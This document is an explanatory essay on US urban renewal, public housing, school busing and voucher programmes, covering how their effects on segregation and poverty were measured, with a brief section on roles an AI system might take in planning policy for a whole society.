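# Lessons from planned social optimization for AI that steers whole societies

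## What it means to plan outcomes for a whole population

Planned social optimization means trying to improve a stated outcome for a whole population by choosing an intervention centrally. The planner, which makes that choice, may be a ministry, a city agency or, in proposals now under discussion, an AI system. Governments planned this way throughout the twentieth century in farming, industry, public health and housing.

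American slum clearance is among the best documented cases. Under the Housing Act of 1949, the federal government paid cities at least two-thirds of the net cost of buying run-down land, clearing it and selling it for redevelopment. Collins and Shester (2011), in *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States*, count more than 2,100 projects by the time new funding ended in 1974, with grants of about $53 billion in 2009 dollars. The projects approved by mid-1966 forced over 300,000 families to move, just over half of them nonwhite.

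A plan for a whole population has five parts that form a loop. The planner starts with a description of the population. It then chooses a target measure, which it will use to judge success, and an intervention meant to change that measure. People respond, sometimes in ways the planner never considered. Finally, the planner receives some information about the result and can use it to correct the description or the plan.

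### One clearance, from survey to aftermath

Project Area B, in Southwest Washington, D.C., was the first district that the capital's Redevelopment Land Agency set out to clear. The agency's surveyors counted 5,012 residents, 97.5% of them Black, in 1,345 dwellings. They classed 64.3% of the dwellings as beyond repair and found that 57.8% had only outside toilets and 29.3% had no electricity. Health officials reported that tuberculosis killed 83.7 people per 100,000 in the surrounding census tract in 1951, compared with 35.5 citywide.

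The description covered buildings and disease. When the U.S. Supreme Court summarized the survey in *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the case that decided whether the project was legal, it gave no figures for how long residents had lived in the district, where they worked or whom they relied on. Plumbing, unlike friendship, was legible in the political scientist James C. Scott's sense that a central authority could sort it into categories and act on them. Even the category "slum" was loose. Congress had not defined the word in the capital's redevelopment law, and had defined "substandard housing conditions" as whatever combination of dilapidation, crowding and poor sanitation the city's Commissioners considered harmful.

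The target was to eliminate those conditions, but Congress attached no number to it. The closest measure was the share of dwellings below standard. Demolishing such dwellings lowers that share regardless of what happens to the families living in them, so the measure could fall to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target. The planners also wanted Southwest Washington to keep housing about the same number of families, in neighbourhoods for all income groups, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recorded in *Schneider v. District of Columbia* (1953).

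The agency would buy all the land in Area B, forcing owners to sell where necessary. Streets, an expressway and other public uses would take more than half of it, and the agency would sell or lease the rest to private developers, who would have to follow the plan. The plan allowed for 750 to 900 dwellings, at least 445 fewer than Area B already had. At least a third of the new dwellings, or 250 to 300, would have low rents. The planners wrote that more low-rent homes would have been economically feasible, but they did not want too many people of one economic group in one place. The owners of a department store objected that their building was not a slum. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, deferring to experts who had concluded that "the area must be planned as a whole".

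The clearest evidence of how people responded comes from neighbouring Area C, where the social work researcher Daniel Thursz traced 96 families five years after they had to leave. According to Carolyn Swope's summary of the study in a local newspaper, almost half had lived in homes that were dilapidated or needed major repairs. Afterwards none did, and 64% liked their new home better than the old one. But 57% were paying more for housing. The share of household heads without work had risen from 52% to 62%, and some residents blamed the longer journey to their jobs. The families had scattered over 37 census tracts, and more than a quarter of residents had not made any new friends in their new neighbourhood. These families had taken part in a relocation services programme, so they may have had more help than most.

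For *Family Relocation Under Urban Renewal in Connecticut* (1963), the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights interviewed 351 displaced families in five cities. Most had found their own housing (83% of white families and 64% of Black families), so officials did not choose where they moved. The share of white families living in all-white neighbourhoods rose from one-fifth before the move to half after it. A planner who controls demolition but leaves several thousand households to find new homes only partly controls where they end up.

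Information about how residents fared after relocation came late. Congress required a public hearing before a federally aided agency acquired land, so residents could object in advance, but a hearing held beforehand could not show what happened to them afterwards. Thursz's study was published in 1966, twelve years after the Supreme Court's decision. In Connecticut, the committee could not interview 186 of the 720 families in its sample because they no longer lived at the addresses the relocation offices supplied.

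### Measuring segregation

Residential segregation is the extent to which groups live apart, in different areas of a city. This wording follows a 1988 definition by the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton, which PhenX quotes in *Race/Ethnic Residential Segregation*. Massey and Denton sorted the ways of measuring segregation into five dimensions, which the U.S. Census Bureau sets out in *Measures of Residential Segregation*. Evenness is how similarly two groups are spread across a city's districts. Exposure is the chance that members of different groups share a district. Concentration is how little land a group occupies, centralization is how near the city centre it lives, and clustering is whether its districts adjoin one another.

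The most widely used measure of evenness is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |a_i/A − b_i/B|

Here a_i is the number of people from the first group living in district i, and A is that group's total in the city; b_i and B are the same quantities for the second group. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, whichever group has the larger share, and Σ means adding the differences over all districts. The formula, which Howard University explains in *The Dissimilarity Index*, halves the sum because every surplus in one district reappears as a shortfall elsewhere. The result runs from 0, when both groups are distributed across the districts in the same proportions, to 1, when no district contains members of both.

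In a hypothetical city with two districts, North has 800 members of group A and 1,000 of group B, and South has 200 of A and 3,000 of B. North therefore holds 0.80 of group A and 0.25 of group B, while South holds 0.20 and 0.75, so the difference in each district is 0.55. The index of dissimilarity, D, is half the sum of these differences, or 0.55. This means that 550 of the 1,000 members of group A would have to move from North to South for each district to be 20% A, like the city.

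The formula doesn't include rents or the condition of the buildings, so a clearance could give every family in North a bathroom and leave D unchanged, or raise it.

D also stays the same when one group grows at the same rate everywhere. If group A doubles in both districts, the index remains at 0.55, but the average member of A now lives in a district that is 52% A, up from 37%. In mid-century American cities with fast-growing Black populations, the index could therefore stay flat while Black residents' exposure to white neighbours fell steeply. PhenX recommends reporting a second index alongside D, partly because D is more prone to statistical bias.

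### What urban renewal was supposed to improve

The U.S. Congress's stated objectives in the *Housing Act of 1949* were more housing, slum clearance and "a decent home and a suitable living environment for every American family". President Truman gave the same purposes in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Housing Act of 1949* (Truman Library, 1949). Title I, the part of the act that paid for clearance, does not mention race or segregation. The common summary of the housing record, that planners set out to reduce segregation and made it worse, is therefore wrong about the aim of urban renewal.

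Nothing in the passage of the Act where Congress calls for "well-planned, integrated residential neighborhoods" refers to race, though a modern reader might assume it does. In *Berman*, the Supreme Court used "integrated" to describe a plan that combined homes with schools, churches, parks and shops. When the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights asked relocation officials in 14 cities about using their work to reduce segregation, almost all replied that this was "neither their responsibility nor within their authority".

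Renewal's planners were not trying to change segregation, so if renewal increased it, that was a side effect. They were trying to improve housing, and the results for the Washington families' housing were good. The distinction matters because a planner that misses its target needs a better intervention, while one that does damage outside its target needs to measure more things. Other programmes, such as school desegregation, did aim to change segregation, so a claim that a plan worsened what it targeted has to be checked against that programme's stated aim.

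Stated aims are not always the real ones. *The Effects of the Great Migration on Urban Renewal* (2021), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, shows that cities undertook more renewal projects and displaced more families when more Black migrants arrived from the South. This could be because officials used clearance against Black neighbourhoods or because they were responding to crowding in the old housing that migrants could get, and the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

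### How to tell what a plan caused

Judging whether a programme caused a change means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. The counterfactual is unobserved, and a before-and-after comparison does not show it. Thursz's household heads were five years older when he found them, and some would have stopped working anyway, so the rise in the share without work, from 52% to 62%, cannot all be attributed to the clearance.

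One way to judge a programme's effect is to compare cities that had it with a city that did not. Wolff's doctoral dissertation in sociology, *Urban Renewal*, compared Washington and St. Louis, which had renewal programmes in the 1950s, with Cincinnati, which joined only in late 1959. Between 1950 and 1960, Wolff's measure of the segregation of nonwhite residents rose in the two renewal cities and fell in Cincinnati. This is better evidence than a before-and-after figure, but it rests on three cities, and Cincinnati may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to renewal.

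Adding more cities does not solve the problem, because cities chose how much renewal to do. Declining cities may have applied for more money, which would make the programme look worse than it was, or cities with good prospects may have done so, which would make it look better. The migration finding raises another difficulty for studies of segregation. If Black in-migration led cities to clear more land and also changed where white residents chose to live, renewal and segregation would rise together even if neither affected the other.

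One way around this is to use an instrumental variable, an outside circumstance that pushed certain cities into more of the programme for reasons unrelated to how they would otherwise have fared. Collins and Shester used the dates of the state laws that cities needed before they could take land for private redevelopment. Some states delayed these laws for years, leaving their cities less time before the money stopped in 1974. Across 458 cities, each extra year of eligibility brought roughly $10 more in grants per resident.

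Five extra years of eligibility were associated with about $52 more in grants per resident and 1.2% higher family incomes in 1980. If the grants account for the whole income difference, each $100 per resident raised family incomes by about 2.3%. This estimate uses only the part of the funding that followed from the state's timing, so it doesn't reflect how eager or desperate the cities were.

This inference holds only if the timing of the laws affected how much renewal cities did, which the grant figures confirm. The timing must also not have influenced incomes by any other route, or coincided with something else that did, such as faster growth in the states that acted early. Collins and Shester tested this last possibility on about 1,500 rural counties, where urban renewal should have had little effect. If early-acting states had simply been growing faster, their rural counties should have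 done better too, but they did not.

The check is persuasive but limited in scope. In *How to evaluate estate renewal*, What Works Growth rates the study four out of five for rigour but points out that city-level figures can miss harm from displacement between neighbourhoods. The sample also excludes Washington, so the study provides no estimate for the families of Area B.

### Three roles for an AI system

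AI systems could enter this loop in three roles, which leave officials with different amounts of control. One role is to advise. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, from Schneier on Security, describes a model that the French government built to help its parliament consider amendments, and reports that a fifth of staff in US state legislatures were using AI. Such a system may improve the description or draft the intervention, while people choose the target and are responsible for the decision.

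A system that designs policy searches through possible interventions, such as tax schedules, for the one that scores best on a measure officials have chosen. The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of measure. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) observe that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimize. They also doubt that a single goal suits a society.

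An AI system that governed a society would gather data describing the population, act on it, watch how people responded and revise the plan. It might eventually choose the plan's goals as well. No government has handed over that much control, but people who work on advanced AI are debating the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes it but concedes that the only less bad alternative he knows of is never to build superintelligent systems.

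## What urban renewal and public housing did to segregation

The Housing Act of 1949 paid for slum clearance, which became known as urban renewal after Congress amended the law in 1954. The Act also authorized 810,000 more units of public housing, which local authorities had been building with federal money since 1937. Cities often combined the two, building public housing on cleared land or moving displaced families into public housing. But clearance and public housing changed neighbourhoods in nearly opposite ways, so their effects on segregation need separate treatment.

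### From a finding of blight to a cleared site

Once its state had passed the necessary law, a city set up a local public agency, which picked a district and declared it blighted, largely by its own standard. The agency held public hearings, got the city council's approval and asked the federal Housing and Home Finance Agency for permission to plan the project in detail. The plan had to cover present and future land uses, changes to streets and utilities, help for displaced households and businesses, and costs.

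Once federal officials approved the plan, the agency bought the land. It negotiated with owners where it could and otherwise used eminent domain, the power to force a sale. It then demolished the buildings, improved the streets and sold the land to developers. If a city spent $9 million on buying and clearing a district and sold the land for $3 million, the federal government covered at least $4 million of the $6 million net cost. The city could pay the rest in cash or in kind. The typical project took more than ten years, according to Collins and Shester.

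Much of the land cleared for urban renewal did not return to housing. By mid-1966, cities had proposed to clear nearly 57,000 acres, and they planned to use about 35% of it for housing, 27% for streets and 28% for industry and commerce. A survey of 1,155 projects, cited in *The Effects of the Great Migration on Urban Renewal*, found that two-thirds of the sites were mainly residential before renewal and only 43% were afterwards. *Renewing Inequality* (Nelson, Cebul and colleagues, 2017) describes a shift over time from housing towards commercial and industrial redevelopment. Congress had made this easier in 1954 by allowing more non-residential projects. It also encouraged cities to repair buildings instead of demolishing them, but by the end of 1962 repairs accounted for less than 1% of project costs.

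### Who had to move

By June 1966, cities had cleared, or had approval to clear, more than 400,000 homes. Of the at least 300,000 families who had to leave, 54% were nonwhite, the category the federal figures used. History News Network's *Tearing Down Black America* puts the Black share at 55% or more and the number of people displaced at perhaps 1.2 million. *The Long-Run Implications of Slum Clearance* (LaVoice, 2019) reports a nonwhite share of 58% in the 28 large cities it covers. In Baltimore, 74% of the more than 8,600 displaced families were families of colour, according to the University of Richmond. Small places took part too. Greenville, North Carolina, displaced 207 families of colour and 11 white families.

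The true totals are almost certainly higher, because the detailed figures stop in 1966, eight years before new funding ended, and count families but not people who lived alone. The figures are also estimates that cities sent to the federal government. *The Effects of the Great Migration on Urban Renewal* reports that some cities recorded families of colour as white, which would make the racial gap look smaller than it was.

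Most families got little help with the move. Copeland (2023), in *Urban Renewal Archive*, writes that Black families almost always went without the relocation money and assistance that the law promised. LaVoice reports a less extreme result from a federal survey of displaced families in the summer of 1964, in which 70% had found their new homes without the agency's help.

### What happened to the neighbourhoods

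To see what clearance did to a district, LaVoice mapped about 200 projects that began before 1965 and followed the affected census tracts from 1940 to 2000. Researchers use these tracts, which usually hold a few thousand people, to approximate neighbourhoods. Uncleared slums in the same city make a poor comparison because families from the cleared district may have moved there, so LaVoice used similar slums in cities where late state laws had limited renewal. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which estimates the effect of clearance as the change in the cleared tracts minus the change in the comparison tracts.

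*Building Segregation* (Bressler 2025) is a similar study of public housing. Its dataset covers over a million units in more than 8,000 projects built between 1935 and 1973, but its estimates use only 814 projects, with 300,964 units in 822 tracts, mainly because many tracts lacked continuous records back to 1930. Bressler paired each tract that had a project with a tract in the same county that never received public housing. The paired tracts had similar populations, Black shares, incomes, rents and employment over the previous two decades, and urban renewal had affected either both or neither. They had also changed in similar ways before construction, which makes it more believable that the projects caused the later differences between them.

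| Change relative to comparison tracts | After clearance (LaVoice) | After public housing (Bressler) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 13% lower density | 16–17% more people |
| Black share of residents | 5 points lower | 5.8 points higher |
| Median income | 16% higher | 15.3% lower |
| Median rent | 24% higher | 10.1% lower |

The clearance figures come from the 2019 draft of LaVoice's study and are averages over the decades after a project began. The published abstract reports changes in the same directions. The public housing figures are for the third decade after construction, except for population, which stayed 16–17% higher in later decades.

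These changes were measured for places, not for individual people. Median income in a project tract could fall by 15% without anyone becoming poorer, simply because poorer people moved into new subsidized flats. Bressler makes the same point about the tenants, many of whom may have had better, cheaper and more secure homes than private landlords offered. As late as 1999, about two-thirds of public housing residents said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their housing.

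The effects depended heavily on what a city built on the cleared land. Where projects were mostly residential, LaVoice found no clear fall in the number of homes, and rents rose by 18%. Where most of the land went to offices, stadiums, roads and the like, the number of homes per unit of area fell by 21% and rents rose by 36%. The fall in the Black share is LaVoice's least secure result, because the Black share in the cleared tracts was already following a different trend before the clearance.

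Public housing had much weaker effects on the surrounding area. In tracts bordering a project tract and within a kilometre of a project, median income was 2.7% lower in the first decade and 4.8% lower in the second, after which Bressler could not distinguish the gap from zero. The racial make-up of these tracts hardly changed on average. This counts against an older claim, which Bressler associates with the historian Kenneth Jackson, that public housing helped drive white residents out of whole sections of the city.

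Bressler also looked at children from low-income families, born between 1978 and 1983, who grew up in these neighbourhoods. As adults, those from project tracts ranked 1.7 percentile points lower in the national income distribution than those from the paired tracts, and the share in prison or jail in 2010 was half a percentage point higher. About half of each gap remained after Bressler adjusted for the tracts' income and racial make-up in 1970. No comparable figures exist for children who grew up in the same places before the projects were built, so Bressler does not treat the gaps as proven effects of public housing.

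Whether the projects made their cities more segregated is less clear than the title *Building Segregation* implies. The dissimilarity index tends to rise when a district's racial make-up moves away from the city's and to fall when it moves towards it. Project tracts were 27.8% Black on average at the outset, so in a city that was 15% Black, for example, a further rise in the tracts' Black share would widen the gap between them and the city. But Bressler found no change in the Black population after twenty years in tracts that started at 12% Black or more. It grew in tracts that started below 12%, including some with almost no Black residents, and there the new tenants would at first have made the tract more like the city.

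White departures could undo any mixing that public housing created. Bressler found that white residents left tracts that had started between 1% and 12% Black. This is consistent with tipping, but the cut-offs came from earlier research and the test does not show why people left. Tract figures can also miss segregation within a tract, since an all-Black project in an otherwise white tract counts as mixing. Bressler did not estimate a city-wide index, so the net effect of public housing on the dissimilarity index remains unknown.

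The effect of clearance on segregation depends on where displaced families went. LaVoice also compared each cleared tract with a weighted average of uncleared tracts in the same city that had been similar beforehand. After clearance, the Black share levelled off in the cleared tracts but kept rising in the others. We would expect this pattern if Black families moved from demolished districts to the nearest similar ones, although migration from the South could have produced some of it. The pattern also fits Wolff's finding that segregation rose in Washington and St. Louis but fell in Cincinnati. There is fairly good evidence that renewal moved Black residents around within cities, but the evidence that it raised segregation across whole cities is much weaker than the programme's reputation suggests.

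### How a city can gain while its poorest residents lose

The results look much better for cities as a whole. Collins and Shester estimate that each additional $100 per resident in renewal grants raised family incomes and also raised the median value of owner-occupied homes in 1980 by 6.9%. They estimate that the population and the number of homes rose by 9 to 11%, but these two estimates were much smaller when based only on delays caused by state courts. The median city received $122 per resident, so the implied gains are substantial. The effect on incomes was still present in 2000, long after the construction money had been spent.

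Collins and Shester found that renewal did not measurably raise the typical adult's years of schooling or lower the Black share of a city's population, as it might have if cities only appeared richer because renewal had driven out the poor. Adjusting for both measures left the estimated gains slightly larger. What Works Growth points out that this test could miss some displacement, because households that left the city could have been replaced by others of the same race and schooling but with higher incomes.

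Even if the city-wide gains were real, they are compatible with serious losses for the people displaced, partly because of how the outcomes were defined. A median is the value for the household in the middle. In a city of five households, for example, incomes might be $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. If the two poorest each lose $5,000 and the others gain 10%, the median rises from $30,000 to $33,000 and the mean rises by $400, even though the poorest household has lost half its income.

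The property figures are even less informative about the displaced, because they cover only owner-occupied homes. Cleared districts had more renters than other districts, and rising property values mostly hurt renters. The poverty rate is the measure most relevant to the poorest residents. Collins and Shester's estimates suggest that it fell, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

LaVoice used a simple model to work out which poor households would gain or lose from clearance. Low-income households in a city choose between a cheap, low-quality neighbourhood and a somewhat better, more expensive one. Clearance removes homes from the cheap neighbourhood and improves what remains. Both changes raise rents there, and the very poorest lose in every version of the model because they would have preferred the old neighbourhood at the old rent. The effect on the others depends on which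 way people move. If the improvement attracts people from the better neighbourhood, rents there fall and most households are better off. If the loss of homes forces people out of the cheap neighbourhood, they bid up rents in the better one as well, and all low-income households in the city are worse off.

Population fell in the cleared tracts relative to similar tracts in the same city, while rents changed similarly in both. LaVoice took this as a sign that the loss of homes outweighed the improvement, and concluded that renewal hurt low-income households throughout the city.

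This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the better neighbourhood cannot add homes. Collins and Shester's estimates suggest that cities with more renewal ended up with more housing overall, which should have eased rents. But the poor might not have benefited, because the total stock could have grown while the supply of cheap homes shrank. Each $100 per resident in grants lowered the share of homes built before 1940 by an estimated three percentage points, and cleared districts had older buildings and lower rents than the rest of the city. Settling the question would require data on the rents that the poorest tenants paid across a whole city, before and after, which neither study has.

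Geography accounts for some of the remaining difference. Collins and Shester found only weak effects for whole counties, so central cities may have drawn some of their gains from the suburbs. The two studies' evidence also comes mostly from different places. Nearly all the industrial states of the Northeast and Midwest passed their enabling laws within a year or two of 1949, so Collins and Shester's method had little variation to use there. Their more precise results come from adding the South and West, whereas LaVoice studied the largest cities, several of them in the industrial belt.

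Black residents may have shared in the gains. In *Divided by Design*, a student article, Suria applied Collins and Shester's method to Black and white residents separately and found lower Black poverty between 1990 and 2010 in cities that had received more renewal money. However, the article's units are unclear, and Suria acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether the displaced people had stayed. The finding is more a reason to do the analysis properly than a result to rely on.

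### Mistake, purpose or veto

Many people at the time thought the losses in Black neighbourhoods were intended, rather than something planners had failed to foresee or count. In a passage that LaVoice quotes, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights asked in 1959 whether cities were using slum clearance for "Negro clearance". Four years later the writer James Baldwin helped popularize a phrase already common in Black neighbourhoods, that urban renewal meant "Negro removal". If Baldwin was right, renewal is a poor example of failed planning, because the plan did what the people in charge wanted.

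The competing explanations lead to different predictions. If the damage was a mistake, cities should have chosen districts by the condition of their buildings, regardless of race. If the purpose was to remove Black residents, cities should have been more likely to clear Black districts than white districts in similar condition, and the arrival of Black migrants should have led to more clearance than the arrival of white ones. A city that mainly wanted higher tax revenue, a motive History News Network emphasizes, would have cleared poor districts on valuable land whoever lived there. If planners proposed something less segregated and others blocked it, the sites on the original list should differ from the sites where housing was built.

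To test the role of race, LaVoice used only housing and economic characteristics to calculate how likely each tract was to be cleared, then compared tracts with similar odds. Among the quarter of tracts with the highest predicted odds, those with an above-average share of Black residents were more than twice as likely to be cleared. The pattern held in the top tenth. The draft gives a range of two to three times, while the published article, *The long-run implications of slum clearance* (LaVoice 2024), gives twice. Although the programme was meant to remove bad housing, the share of houses in need of major repairs did not predict clearance once LaVoice had accounted for the other characteristics.

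That is hard to reconcile with a neutral survey of buildings, but it does not prove that removal was the goal. Census figures leave out much that an agency would have cared about, including how effectively residents could resist. In cities where Black residents had little political power, an agency that wanted land with as little trouble as possible would have taken it in Black neighbourhoods more often than in white ones. The result for the families was the same either way, but the remedy would be more power for residents if agencies were avoiding resistance, and different officials if removal was the goal.

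*The Effects of the Great Migration on Urban Renewal*, by Shi and co-authors, tests whether Black migration led to more urban renewal in 713 cities outside the South. Black migrants might have chosen cities with growing economies that were also more likely to start renewal projects, so the researchers, like Collins and Shester, used an instrumental variable. They used conditions in southern farming and mining counties, along with the routes earlier migrants had taken, to predict how many Black migrants each city would receive between 1940 and 1950. People from western Mississippi, for example, tended to follow the Illinois Central railway to Chicago, while people from the east of the state were more likely to go to St. Louis. When farm work disappeared in western Mississippi, more Black migrants went to Chicago for reasons unrelated to conditions in the city.

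A city that moved up ten percentile points in Black migration became 11 percentage points more likely to undertake at least one renewal project, where the average likelihood was 67%. The number of families that cities expected to displace also rose, by the equivalent of 0.3% of all households. White migration from the South had no such association with renewal, as the removal explanation predicts.

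Crowding could still explain the contrast, because landlords and neighbours confined Black newcomers, but not white ones, to a small part of the housing stock. The paper also notes that white southerners may have gone to different kinds of places for different reasons. The displacement figures are ambiguous too. Black migration raised the displacement of white families by 0.16% of all households in a city and that of nonwhite families by 0.18%, a difference well within the margin of error. Because nonwhite households were a small minority in most of these cities, these nearly equal figures imply a far higher risk for each nonwhite family.

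Segregation in public housing was written policy, so there is less need to infer motives. The Public Works Administration, which built the first federal projects in the 1930s, followed a "neighborhood composition rule" that assigned each project the racial make-up of its surroundings. Many large housing authorities kept such a rule until a ban on racial segregation in 1954. Officials did not always follow the rule. Techwood Homes in Atlanta, finished in 1936 for white tenants only, replaced a low-income neighbourhood where Black and white families had both lived. In *The Color of Law*, Richard Rothstein uses cases like this to argue that government created segregation in places where it had not existed.

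The historian Arnold Hirsch gave a more complicated account of Chicago in *Making the Second Ghetto*. In Bressler's summary, the Chicago Housing Authority first planned projects throughout the city, but white neighbourhoods fought back fiercely, and the projects ended up concentrated in mostly Black areas on the South and West Sides. Bressler checked for the same pattern in Philadelphia, where the housing authority proposed 21 projects after the Housing Act of 1954 and dropped many of them after white opposition. Using an old map, Bressler located 12 neighbourhoods where proposed projects were never built. A very small share of their residents were Black, and their unemployment was lower than in the neighbourhoods where the authority did build.

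In these two cities, the housing officials' first plans would have produced less segregation than the projects they built. The outcome was "intended" only if the planner includes the politicians and white residents who decided which sites survived. National figures can't separate the influence of these groups from that of the officials, but they show that the final sites were related to both poverty and race. About 12.6% of the tracts in Bressler's sample received a project. With other characteristics held constant, a tract's chance of receiving one was 4.4 percentage points higher if its unemployment was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, and 3.6 points higher if its Black share was one standard deviation higher.

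Bressler also argues that the projects largely matched the racial make-up of their surroundings, but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. After the adjustments, where a neighbourhood's Black share was ten percentage points higher, its project's Black share was only 2.7 points higher. The tenant figures also date from the 1970s, by which time many projects had changed a great deal.

Some scholars dispute how much of the blame government deserves. LaVoice points to research by economists, including Leah Boustan on the postwar decades, which finds that white households' own decisions to leave also drove segregation. Bressler's results give this objection some support. Only about one tract in eight had a project, the Black share in those tracts rose by about six percentage points, and the racial make-up of neighbouring tracts barely changed. Effects of that size cannot explain most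 of the segregation in American cities, though Bressler's results do not cover the federal mortgage and highway programmes that Rothstein also discusses. Other scholars, including Edward Goetz, defend the public housing programme itself, arguing that a few notorious projects and the wider troubles of postwar cities gave it a worse reputation than it deserved.

Planner error does explain much of the concentration of poverty inside the projects. Congress limited construction costs, and housing authorities built plainly to avoid competing with private landlords. Authorities also tightened the income limits for tenants, and federal rules gave priority to the neediest applicants. Each choice had a defensible reason, but together they drove out working families, left the projects with poorer tenants and too little money, and produced cheap buildings that wore out quickly. Pruitt-Igoe in St. Louis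 opened in 1954 to praise as a model development. It lost its better-off residents and its maintenance funding, and demolition began in 1972.

A planner with good forecasts of who would apply, who would leave and what repairs would cost might have avoided much of that. The same forecasts might not have prevented segregation. Hirsch found that officials had argued among themselves about whether public housing would spread segregation or reduce it, so at least some of them knew the risk. Better forecasts would not have won over the residents who blocked sites in Philadelphia, and an authority that wanted to keep Black and white tenants apart could have used the forecasts to do so more effectively.

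## Programmes that set out to reduce segregation

Urban renewal is a weak test of whether a central plan can mix a population, because its planners were not trying to. To reduce segregation, American judges assigned children to schools by race, and housing agencies gave poor families vouchers to rent in better-off areas. With the same aim, Singapore capped each ethnic group's share of every public housing block, and Denmark ordered municipalities to break up estates where most residents have roots outside the West.

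There is some evidence that segregation itself does harm. Chyn and Haggag (2023), in *Lasting Effects of Segregation on Political Behavior and Economic Opportunity*, summarize their work with Bryan Stuart on 121 American cities. Nineteenth-century railway lines cut some cities into more pieces than others, and the more divided cities became more segregated once Black migrants arrived. Using only that difference, the three economists estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in segregation lowers the adult income of children from the very poorest families by 4.5 percentile ranks and local government spending per person by 39%. The spending estimate is large enough to be suspect, since railways may have shaped city economies in other ways, but the income result gives planners a reason to want mixing.

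### School busing

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), but most southern districts barely changed for a decade. In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Board of Education* (1971), the Court allowed federal judges to set rough racial targets for schools and to order districts to bus children across town to meet them. Parents who objected could pay for a private school or move to another district.

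The second route became much easier after 1974, when the Court struck down a plan for Detroit that included 53 suburban districts. From then on, judges could rarely send buses across a district line. A northern city might have dozens of suburban districts around it, but in much of the South one district covered a whole county, as in Charlotte, so a family had to move a long way to escape the order.

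School segregation in the South fell quickly between 1968 and 1972. The share of Black pupils whose schools were at least 90% minority dropped from 78% to 25%, according to figures compiled by the political scientist Gary Orfield. Busing accounts for only part of the decline, because judges also redrew attendance zones and the federal government threatened to withhold money from districts that refused to desegregate.

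Court-ordered school desegregation helped Black children. The economist Jonathan Guryan compared districts that began their plans at different dates and found that the plans of the 1970s cut Black dropout rates by two to three percentage points and did not significantly change the rates for white pupils. Rucker Johnson followed children born between 1945 and 1968 into middle age. He found that Black children who had spent more years in desegregated schools earned more, were healthier and were less likely to go to prison, and that white children did no worse. Johnson attributes much of the gain to smaller classes and higher spending in the schools that Black children attended after desegregation. If he is right, a government could in principle have achieved part of the benefit by spending more on Black children's schools, without moving any pupils.

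Black communities also bore much of the burden. Districts often closed Black schools rather than send white children to them, so Black pupils had the longer rides. Owen Thompson estimates that full integration cut Black teacher employment in a southern district by about a third.

The dispute over white flight began in 1975, when the sociologist James Coleman and two colleagues reported that large cities lost white pupils faster when they desegregated. Coleman's opposition was awkward for supporters of busing, who had relied on his earlier research. Thomas Pettigrew and Robert Green replied that the result depended on which cities were in the sample, and that cities without court orders were also losing white residents. Few of Coleman's cities were under busing orders during the years he studied.

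Later research largely supports Coleman on the direction of the effect and his critics on its size. Sarah Reber used the dates of court orders and found that white enrolment fell after a plan began, and fell further where families had more neighbouring districts to move to. Nathaniel Baum-Snow and Byron Lutz found that most of the white pupils who left went to suburban districts, and fewer went to private schools. They also found that desegregation explained only a small part of the general movement from cities to suburbs between 1960 and 1990.

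White flight can reduce Black pupils' exposure to white classmates without changing the dissimilarity index. If every school in a district goes from 60% white to 40% white, the index between schools stays at zero, but the average Black pupil's exposure falls by a third. For this reason, Christine Rossell, who at first disputed Coleman's finding but later reported substantial white losses herself, argued that voluntary transfers to specialist "magnet" schools would produce more contact in the long run than compulsory busing.

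Charlotte's desegregation programme ended after federal courts barred the district from using race in school assignments. The district redrew its boundaries for 2002, and about half of its pupils were assigned to a new school. Stephen Billings, David Deming and Jonah Rockoff compared pupils from the same neighbourhood who ended up on opposite sides of a new boundary. Both white and minority pupils scored lower on high school exams when their assigned school had more minority pupils. Among minority boys, such an assignment also led to considerably more crime. The district had given its high-poverty schools extra resources, but these did not prevent the damage, which suggests that money alone would not have been enough.

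The same boundaries affected pupils' politics. According to Chyn and Haggag, a white pupil whose assigned school had a minority share ten percentage points higher was two points (12%) less likely to register as a Republican more than a decade later. Both Charlotte studies compare neighbours, so they measure how a school's make-up affects its pupils but do not cover families who had already left the county because of busing.

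Integration in other districts also depended on the court order staying in force. Sean Reardon and colleagues studied more than 200 school districts that courts released from supervision between 1991 and 2009, and found that segregation gradually rose again after release, compared with districts still under orders.

### Vouchers and relocation

Dorothy Gautreaux and other tenants sued the Chicago Housing Authority in 1966 for confining public housing to Black neighbourhoods. The resulting programme offered Black families a rent subsidy for a private flat, usually in an area less than 30% Black. About 7,100 families moved between 1976 and 1998, more than half of them to the suburbs. Nobody had to take part, and staff screened out some applicants for debts or poor housekeeping.

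The sociologist James Rosenbaum compared families who moved to the suburbs with families who received flats in the city. Among the children he traced, 54% of the suburban group went to college, compared with 21% of the city group. The sample was small, many families could not be found, and those who accepted a suburban flat may already have been more ambitious. Eric Chyn, Robert Collinson and Danielle Sandler have since obtained much better data by linking the programme's files to government records. Their results support his, as they found that children placed in mostly white neighbourhoods later earned more and had more wealth.

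The programme was too small to change segregation in Chicago much. It moved roughly 25,000 people in a city with over a million Black residents. Even if every move had reduced segregation, the dissimilarity index would have fallen by only about 0.02, from close to 0.9.

Moving to Opportunity assigned families by lottery so that its results would not depend on which families chose to move. Between 1994 and 1998, the federal housing department enrolled about 4,600 families from public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, and divided them into three groups. One group received vouchers usable only in areas with less than 10% poverty, along with help finding a flat. Another received ordinary vouchers, and the third received neither voucher. About half of the families offered a restricted voucher used it. The restriction was based on poverty, not race, and most of those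 who moved still lived in neighbourhoods with large minority populations.

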